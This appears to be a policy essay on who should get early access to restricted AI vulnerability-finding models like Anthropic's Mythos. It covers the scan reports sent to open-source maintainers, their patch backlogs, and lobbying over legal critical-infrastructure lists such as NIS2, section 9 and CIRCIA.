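To apply for Anthropic's free AI security scans, a maintainer submits a file describing the project and an isolated test environment without internet access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Anthropic had received 116 applications by the time of the announcement. It judges each one individually and looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. These criteria measure reach, which the maintainers of a small project deep inside other people's software may find hard to prove.

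Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that the scanner is also meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. XZ would have been an awkward case because it was critical to Linux, but Collin was telling impatient users in 2022 that he had limited time for an unpaid project. A maintainer in that position might benefit more from another person to help than from more reports.

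### More reports than patches

Nobody at Anthropic checks the scanner's reports before they go out, because human review had become the slowest step in the company's own search for vulnerabilities. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

Many of the people who find and fix flaws have had bad experiences with AI-written reports. TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports* describes an earlier wave, when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, complained of receiving "AI slop" regularly and in large amounts. Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for open-source projects, warned that false alarms could drive developers away from open source altogether.

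AI reports have since improved a great deal. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially helpful because an engineer can verify them immediately.

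Anthropic tested an early version of the scanner on 48 projects and had professional testers assess 97 of its high- and critical-severity findings. They judged 85 good enough to send under the company's disclosure policy. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. This was the company's own test, and it left out less serious findings, which also take time to read. Anthropic admits that reports can exaggerate a flaw's severity or be wrong about which threats a project is meant to protect against.

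So false alarms are no longer the main difficulty. Even if every report is correct, someone has to write, test and publish the fix. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
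| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers are paying attention to the reports and had responded to 3,635 of them by November.

The share is low partly because maintainers had only recently received some of the reports. In May Anthropic also thought it was undercounting fixes, since some projects don't announce them. But it accepted that the figures also showed "a genuine problem" and that its model was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", according to SecurityWeek. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches, according to longform.social. Operators also still have to install the maintainers'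 629 patches.

About 3,200 of the reported findings went to maintainers without an outside security firm checking them first, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything the model found. In October the figure had been close to 5,000, according to Infobae. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals fell because many reports duplicated the company's other findings, and because the company stopped counting some reports it had withdrawn. Maintainers still lost any time they spent reading the duplicates.

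One company working from one database can report the same flaw twice, and thousands of operators searching separately would do so far more often. Suppose 1,000 hospitals and utilities got access in the same week and scanned the open-source components in their systems. Many use the same components, so the volunteers who maintain the encryption library could get hundreds of reports of a single mistake. There are already signs of such overlap. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 published cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

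This is a practical argument for giving maintainers access first. They can search their own code once, discard the duplicates and have fixes ready before thousands of operators start looking. A developer that prefers to start with operators could at least send the operators' findings through a single clearing point, which is what the US executive order's clearinghouse is supposed to be.

Overloading maintainers is itself a security risk. Jia Tan gained control of XZ partly because its maintainer was short of time and users were pressing him to accept help. A large number of accurate reports could put other maintainers in the same position, with a stranger offering to take over some of the work.

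### The equipment makers' complaint

Suppliers have more staff than volunteers do, but makers of operational technology were still pressing for a place in Glasswing in May 2026. Nextgov reported their complaint, citing four unnamed people who knew about the discussions. One said there was "definitely an annoyance" in the industry and that those choosing the first members hadn't been thinking about industrial systems. Two said talks about access were under way.

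The people who complained stood to gain a valuable tool, but they had a good case. A month earlier, a US government advisory had warned that Iranian-backed hackers were disrupting infrastructure through control equipment made by Rockwell Automation. Rockwell's customers usually have to wait for the company to fix flaws in its code.

Equipment makers then began to join. Many of the roughly 150 members that Anthropic added on June 2 were suppliers, and some came from the hardware industry. The complaint may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic didn't mention it in the announcement and choosing that many members must have taken some time. Hitachi announced its membership on June 5, less than three weeks after forming a strategic partnership with Anthropic. Rockwell Automation announced on September 15 that it had joined and that its security teams were using Claude Mythos 5.

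Rockwell, whose equipment was under attack in the spring, waited about five months after Glasswing began, if it joined when it said it did. A customer's water system was exposed throughout, whatever the customer's own legal status.

NIS2 would have served these companies better than their complaint suggests. Annex II includes manufacturers of electrical equipment and machinery, so a large European maker of industrial controllers would normally be an important entity. In the United States, it would fall under the critical manufacturing sector. The complaint is therefore a stronger objection to a list of operators alone than to using all of NIS2.

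The gap is wider for companies that sell only software. A firm that makes control software for pumps, but not the pumps themselves, may be outside NIS2 even if its customers run half a country's waterworks. Where NIS2 does cover an equipment maker, it requires the company to secure the networks it uses, while the Cyber Resilience Act deals with the products it sells. An AI developer would therefore learn little from a supplier's NIS2 status about whether the supplier fixes its products promptly. The developer could ask how long the supplier took to fix the last ten serious flaws that outsiders reported.

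### Why the law protects researchers but doesn't list them

NIS2's definition of an entity includes natural persons, so independent researchers aren't excluded simply for being individuals. A sole trader who runs a DNS service for the public, for example, could be an essential entity. But looking for flaws in other people's software isn't one of the directive's listed activities. Selling security services to businesses is listed, so a testing company with 60 staff may be an important entity, though a freelancer who does the same work is below the size threshold.

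Recital 58 of NIS2 acknowledges that outsiders often discover vulnerabilities and says that manufacturers should have a way to receive their reports. In some countries, researchers who probe a system without clear permission may face prosecution or a lawsuit. Recital 60 therefore encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. States don't have to do either, so researchers' legal protection may vary across the EU.

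Each state also names one of its national response teams as coordinator, a trusted intermediary between the person reporting a flaw and the supplier. The coordinator can find the right contact, help the researcher and negotiate when to publish. Under Article 12, a researcher may ask to report anonymously. Anonymity makes sense for someone who fears a lawsuit, but no developer will give early access to a restricted model to a person who won't identify themselves.

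The coordinators could still help with access, because they see which researchers send accurate reports and keep flaws confidential until a patch is ready. With a researcher's consent, a coordinator could confirm that record to an AI developer, so the researcher wouldn't have to publish every report. The directive doesn't give coordinators this job, so it would be an extra service. It would reach some countries before others, because several states still had no national disclosure policy in 2026.

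### A record of findings instead of a designation

Public records already identify some of the people who find flaws. When a vulnerability receives a CVE number, its identifier in an international catalogue, the entry or the supplier's notice often credits the finder. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a security company's name as one form of supporting evidence in applications for Red Team Access. An individual with the same credit can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access.

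A researcher might get round this by registering a company and having their next CVE credited to it, though their skills would be the same as before. The company would still have to meet the tier's security requirements, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who has the right document.

The limit affects the quality of researchers' reports. Defense Access allows independent bug bounty work (finding flaws for rewards under a company's published rules) but reserves exploit development for the red-team tier. Arapov finds that reports with a working exploit are the easiest to verify, and researchers with only Defense Access may be unable to produce them.

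Counting CVE credits would also become a poor test as AI improves. If a model can find 50 minor flaws in a weekend, 50 credits show that someone had access to a model. A better record would list how many of a researcher's findings the maintainers confirmed and fixed, how serious those flaws were, and whether the researcher supplied a usable patch. Maintainers could vouch for people whose reports had saved them time. Newcomers would need to build such a record with public models or the weaker tiers.

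### Holding one person to account

Developers can reasonably answer that individuals are harder to vet and hold to account than organisations. Anthropic requires background checks and approvals for Red Team Access, and an organisation must also control its staff's devices and accounts and limit what those devices can send out. A researcher working alone can't run an independent background check on themselves, and has no colleagues to notice if they start testing a power plant without permission.

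XZ is the most awkward case for anyone who would rely on a record of past work. Jia Tan had made mostly useful public contributions for more than two years, and that record persuaded an experienced maintainer. Nobody appears to have publicly established who was behind the name. An AI developer that admitted researchers based only on their past work might well have admitted Jia Tan.

Checking a passport would have made the deception harder, and both Anthropic and OpenAI do check identity. A state agency could still recruit someone with genuine documents, but it could just as well place that person inside a large company. Organisations also have dishonest and careless employees, and if one has 75 red-team users, any of them could misuse the model. Little public evidence shows whether verified individuals misuse these models more often than organisations do, so the case for treating them differently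 rests mainly on the controls an employer can impose. The lack of those controls is a good reason for caution in giving individuals the strongest tools, but a weaker reason to keep them permanently at the lowest level of access, whatever they have shown they can do.

A university, a foundation or a national response team could supply some of the missing controls by hosting an independent researcher, providing a managed computer, approving each target in advance and monitoring the logs. This would take staff time, and the host would share the blame if something went wrong, so most hosts would probably take only a few people. A talented nineteen-year-old with no contacts would still have to start with Defense Access, a public model and a project whose maintainer has time to read the reports.

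## Whether the legal lists are more neutral than private choice

Organisations lobbied over the critical-infrastructure categories, which can look fairer than a developer's own choice because legislators and presidents drew them up before anyone had a restricted AI model to offer. Being on a list has mostly meant duties, such as reporting cyberattacks or accepting inspections, and many organisations tried to stay off. If the lists also decided who gets early access, some organisations would start lobbying to get on. A developer would also be choosing who gets access from a list that companies had shaped while trying to avoid those duties.

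### Software companies and the 2013 list

This has already happened on a small scale with section 9 of President Obama's 2013 cybersecurity order, which created a confidential list of infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013) forbids the Secretary of Homeland Security from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". The law firm Reed Smith (2013) noted that the final order added consumer services to an exclusion that already covered commercial products.

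The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, had lobbied for the exclusions, according to *Google, Apple and Microsoft may be exempt from Obama’s cybersecurity order* (Engleman, 2013). Its policy director, David LeDuc, argued that the order shouldn't dictate how individual products behave, and that different security rules in each country could become trade barriers. Telephone companies objected to the exclusions, and Marcus Sachs of Verizon said the order left out the people who make the vulnerable products. The telephone companies also had a financial interest, since they didn't want to carry costs that technology companies escaped.

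The trade group got what it asked for, and its lobbying probably helped, though the published record doesn't establish how much. The White House also had its own reason, which was that the order was about power grids and similar systems, not Netflix or Snapchat.

From the beginning, the order told officials to speed up security clearances for staff at infrastructure companies, starting with those on the section 9 list. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to work out how they could better support the security of section 9 infrastructure, so a list that the software industry had helped to keep narrow now guided federal help. The exclusion for commercial and consumer technology still applied, according to CCIA, a trade association of technology companies.

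This exclusion did Microsoft and Google little harm. Both were early members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and neither needed a government list to join. A small company that sells software to power stations may fall under the same exclusion, and it has neither a lobbyist nor a large contract with an AI developer. If section 9 became an eligibility list, companies that had no part in the 2013 lobbying could miss out on early access because of it.

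### The failed bills on systemically important entities

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed requiring the companies that control the most important US infrastructure to prove that their security was adequate. In return, they would get priority for government help and some protection from lawsuits after an attack. Nextgov's *Finance Sector Deals Latest Blow to Cyber Solarium Construct Teetering in NDAA* (2022) describes the opposition when Representative Jim Langevin, who had served on the commission, tried to write part of the proposal into law.

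Langevin's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (2022) proposed that the Secretary of Homeland Security designate up to 200 systemically important entities. These companies might have to report which suppliers and software they depended on, and would get priority for the department's voluntary services and for help after an attack. Intelligence officials would normally have to warn a company of a credible threat within five days, or within 24 hours if an attack was imminent. The House of Representatives passed the amendment in July 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

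Two banking associations wrote to Senate leaders on July 29, arguing that banks already answered to other regulators and that information about their suppliers could leak (GARP, 2022). In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and 17 other associations asked senators to reject the amendment. The signatories included groups representing gas pipelines, insurers, telecoms companies, electrical equipment makers and water professionals. They complained that the promised benefits did not appear in the text. This was only partly fair, because the text did include priority for services and early warnings, though not the protection from lawsuits that the associations wanted.

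The banks and BSA, a software trade group, also argued that the government already had a process for naming such entities. But the 2013 order kept commercial information technology out of that process, so BSA was opposing a new list by citing an old one that excluded its members' products. Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, was especially annoyed with the banks. The amendment would have accepted their existing regulation, and he thought it would mainly affect less regulated sectors that banks rely on, such as cloud services and water.

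In December, Congress dropped the provision from the final bill "after opposition from industry", according to Nextgov's *Key Cyber and Tech Provisions Included—and Excluded—from the Final NDAA* (2022). The evidence that lobbying mattered is fairly strong, since analysts had predicted the result and the opponents left signed letters. But lobbying wasn't the only obstacle. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill had never contained the provision, and an earlier House proposal by John Katko had run into a dispute between the parties. President Biden told CISA in a 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, to identify systemically important entities anyway, but without the cap of 200 or the route to court in Langevin's text.

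### Comments on the CIRCIA reporting rule

Industry groups have pressed CISA to narrow its pending rule under the incident-reporting law CIRCIA, but the effect of that pressure is harder to document. CyberScoop's *Industry’s message on CIRCIA* draws on transcripts of public meetings in June 2026. Two insurance groups wanted their industry removed from the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted it to cover only companies that already report cyberattacks to the nuclear regulator. The Auto Care Association's representative said the rule "includes too many companies", and a group for chemical distributors feared it would cover even small firms.

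CISA had asked whether to change or drop the rule's size test, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Covington reports that many speakers at the meetings wanted to drop it. CISA made no promise, but often asked speakers to suggest wording or objective criteria.

Dropping the size test could change the list a great deal. CISA's 2024 proposal has no separate criterion for food and agriculture, so a food manufacturer with 20,000 staff might no longer be covered. Excluding the manufacturer could be sensible for a reporting rule if CISA doubts that it needs the company's reports, but that doubt would be a poor reason to refuse the company early access to an AI model.

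According to MeriTalk, the contents of the final rule were still unknown in November, so no one outside the government could tell whether the lobbying had worked.

### Root name servers and NIS2

Root name servers are at the top of the domain name system and tell other computers where to find the servers for endings such as .eu or .org. Clark (2022), in *The EU NIS-2 proposal and the DNS*, shows that the European Commission's original proposal for NIS2 covered the operators of these servers. Two European operators, RIPE NCC and Netnod, wanted root servers excluded.

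RIPE NCC responded to the Commission's public consultation and then contacted members of the European Parliament. Marco Hogewoning, its public policy manager, said in 2021 that the lead committee's first report had taken up RIPE NCC's concerns. That October, the committee approved the removal of root servers as part of a package that passed by 70 votes to 3, with one abstention (Hogewoning 2021). Hogewoning reported in *NIS2 update* (2021) that by December the member states had also removed root servers from their version. The final law "should not apply to root name servers" (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 32*).

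Of the four attempts to stay out, the one for root servers has the best evidence that lobbying changed the list. Taylor (2022), in *NISD2*, wrote on RIPE NCC's behalf that it had "actively advocated" the exemption and that the effort had succeeded. But lobbyists have a reason to claim credit. Bart Groothuis, Parliament's lead negotiator, argued that regulating root servers would encourage governments that want state control of the internet, and he may have believed this before RIPE NCC began lobbying.

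The argument for exempting root servers from NIS2 was respectable, and an exemption won by lobbying isn't necessarily a bad one. But the argument had nothing to do with whether root servers need good security. If an AI developer used NIS2 as its eligibility list, an 8-person DNS provider would get access, but running a root server would not qualify an operator.

### Campaigns to add space and AI

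Some industries have sought designation instead. In 2021 Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Calvert introduced a bill to make space a critical infrastructure sector, and in April 2023 a report from the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission made the same case. Supporters pointed out that banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on satellites for accurate time. They wanted a federal agency with clear responsibility for protecting space systems. NSM-22 kept the same sixteen sectors in April 2024, leaving space out.

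In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the new sector would include advanced models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the nonprofit's report, argued that one attack could spread across several other sectors because so many depend on a few models. Maksimov also considered the data centres and other infrastructure behind these models very vulnerable to physical and cyber attacks.

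Designation can bring threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often free. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar cases for themselves. He expected the government to cover advanced AI models eventually, either in a new sector or within an existing one, but predicted a fight between departments over which would be in charge.

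A nonprofit made this proposal, and Johnson's article doesn't show AI companies lobbying for it. If the proposal succeeded, a developer that gave every critical sector early access would also be giving it to its own competitors and suppliers. That might be reasonable, since a stolen model could do a great deal of harm, but it would be a large change to the eligibility list, made for reasons that had little to do with early access.

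These campaigns suggest that companies respond more to the balance of benefits and duties than to the label. Industries ask to join a sector because membership brings some help and few duties, but they resisted the reporting rule and the systemically important entities amendment, which brought clearer duties. Adding early access would shift that balance toward joining for every list.

### The essential-worker list of 2020

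The closest precedent for that shift is CISA's advisory guidance on essential workers, published on March 19, 2020, during the pandemic. Being included in it suddenly became valuable to any business that a governor might close.

CISA issued a longer version nine days later, adding workers at gun manufacturers, gun shops and shooting ranges, and people who provide property services. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, had pressed for inclusion and thanked the administration afterward. The National Association of Realtors had campaigned for real estate agents. CISA published further versions in April, May and August.

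The additions had effects that CISA had no power to order. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, had closed gun shops, but on March 30 he let them reopen by appointment, explaining that he would not have chosen the federal definition himself. Other states wrote their own lists, so an industry left off the federal list could still try to get onto theirs.

The timing is fairly good evidence that lobbying changed the list, but it isn't conclusive, because CISA was also hearing from state officials and correcting a document it had written in a hurry. Some additions were probably items it had forgotten.

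In December 2020 the committee that advises the US government on vaccines also used CISA's categories to help decide who should be vaccinated early. The categories covered far more people than there were doses for, so the committee put about 30 million "frontline" workers, who had to work close to other people, ahead of about 57 million other essential workers. Companies lobbied over this too. Uber's chief executive, for example, asked state governors to give its drivers priority.

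A legal list would name many more organisations than an AI developer could serve at first. The vaccine committee solved the same problem with a separate criterion, exposure to infection, which did not depend on how well an industry had lobbied in March. A developer could similarly rank eligible applicants by how many people their fixes would protect.

CISA could rewrite its guidance in nine days, but a law like NIS2 changes more slowly, and its pending amendments will probably not take effect until 2028. A company that wants early access in 2027 therefore has little to gain from lobbying to join the NIS2 annexes. It would do better to try to influence decisions that officials can make quickly, such as whether a government designates a small organisation, how the Commission defines "eligible entities" in its access guidance, or who goes on a confidential US list. Slow legislation gives a developer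 some protection against a sudden rush to qualify, but only if the developer uses the law itself and not a faster official decision based on it.

### Lobbying a developer instead

Private choice attracts lobbying too. In the spring of 2026, Axios reported that organisations were pressing Anthropic for places in Project Glasswing. Makers of industrial control equipment were among those who complained of being overlooked.

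Outsiders can't tell whether any of this changed the result. Anthropic may have admitted an organisation because it asked persistently, because it was a valuable customer, or because it was already next in line. Axios also noted that restricting access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from these models while keeping them away from attackers. Governments have other weaknesses, but they don't normally sell applicants the thing they are rationing.

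Large infrastructure companies are also getting better organised. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) links the alliance to a loss of faith in the federal government's ability and willingness to help. The alliance has grown from nine founding members to nearly 50 companies in six sectors, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Its members include some of the largest American electricity companies, and it has begun to address threats from AI.

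The Alliance presents itself as a forum for finding shared weaknesses and preparing for a crisis. Neither report shows it lobbying for early access, but it could easily do so, using the same arguments with Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House. JPMorgan Chase already has access through Glasswing. A village waterworks has no one to send to meetings with any of them, so moving the decision from a company to a government would not by itself give the village more influence.

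### What a public record adds

Defenders of the legal lists can reply that lobbying a government at least leaves evidence. About 1,200 people from infrastructure organisations and related groups attended the CIRCIA meetings, according to CISA, and anyone can read the transcripts, the attendee list and the documents attendees submitted afterwards. A hospital that disagrees with the insurers can see what they asked for and respond to it. The letters against Langevin's amendment are signed, and RIPE NCC described its campaign on a public mailing list while it was under way.

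Organisations can lobby Anthropic for early access without leaving a public record. US law requires professional lobbyists to report lobbying members of Congress and senior officials, but nobody has to report lobbying an AI company. The public doesn't know which organisations lobbied Anthropic in April and May, what they offered or which ones it refused.

But only part of the government's work is public. The member states discussed NIS2 in private, and RIPE NCC learned that they had removed root servers from a working document it saw before publication. A less connected organisation would have found out later. The section 9 list and the list of systemically important entities are confidential. So were the names and criteria in the annex that let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 in June 2026. A company could have privately asked a Commerce Department official to add it to that annex,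 and the public would have learned as little about the request as it does about requests to Anthropic.

Open argument doesn't always correct a mistake, either. Verizon and other telephone companies publicly objected to the software exclusion within weeks of the 2013 order, but the exclusion was still in place in 2017. Outsiders could see from the record who wanted the exclusion and who didn't, but the record gave the objectors no power to remove it.

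On this evidence, the legal lists aren't neutral, and lobbying has distorted them most around technology, where a list of who is eligible for early access to fix software would need to be strongest. They are still easier to check than private choice when a legislature or agency works in public, but keeping a government list confidential removes most of that advantage.

### Safeguards for either kind of list

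Published criteria make favours harder to grant, because an official or company has to explain why an applicant qualifies. US asset lists give some support for firm thresholds, since the early database included petting zoos and the later list with thresholds was far shorter. The comparison is rough because the two lists had different purposes. But companies can lobby over the threshold itself, as they did with CIRCIA.

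A cap on the number of places might discourage companies from lobbying to get in. Each company that succeeded would take a place that another wanted, giving the others a reason to object. Langevin's amendment would have allowed no increase above 200 for four years. After that, the secretary could have raised the limit by up to half, at most once every four years, and would have had to publish the new figure. Congress never enacted this cap, so its effect is unknown. A cap for early access would also have to rise much faster as developers gained experience.

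Existing rights to an explanation and an appeal mostly protect organisations that have been listed, rather than those left out. Under section 9, officials must explain a listing to the operator, who can then ask them to reconsider. Langevin's text would have given a company an explanation within 30 days of being added or removed, and let it go to a federal court, but it offered nothing to a company that had never been listed. This makes sense when a list imposes duties, because few organisations object to being left off. An eligibility list instead needs to give refused applicants a written reason and let them appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

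Courts can restrain a government by overturning its designations. In December 2014, US financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important, which would have brought stricter supervision. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation, partly because the regulators had not considered what designation would cost the company. The ruling came about fifteen months after the designation, and defenders' whole head start may not last that long. An appeal over early access would have to finish in days or weeks, and would probably go to an independent reviewer with security clearance rather than a court.

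Expiry dates limit how long a successful lobbyist can benefit. The legal lists can go a year or more between reviews, and a developer may release several models in that time. Access could instead lapse with each major model, or after six months, unless the organisation still met the criteria. By contrast, in October 2026 Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into its highest tier without a new approval for models they already used. The benefit of lobbying also ends when access is no longer scarce. By April 19, 2021, every American adult was eligible for a COVID-19 vaccine, so the earlier places in the queue that trade associations had won no longer mattered. There is little direct evidence that formal expiry dates reduce lobbying, and companies can also lobby for renewal.

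Reserving places would help organisations that have no lobbyist. A developer could keep a fifth of its places for small utilities, volunteer-run software projects and independent researchers, then draw lots among those that pass the security checks. The US government aims to give small businesses at least 23% of the value of its main contracts and has met that goal in most recent years, but its inspectors have found that some of the contracts counted towards it went to large companies. A developer that reserves places should therefore check who controls each applicant, much as NIS2 does when it adds a parent company's staff to those of a small subsidiary.

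A developer could make its selection process easier to check without naming its users, who may fear becoming targets. Every three months it could publish the number of applications and refusals by sector and size of organisation, the most common reasons for refusal, and how many of the organisations it admitted were already paying customers. People could then at least ask why it had refused, for example, nine in ten water utilities but only one in ten banks.
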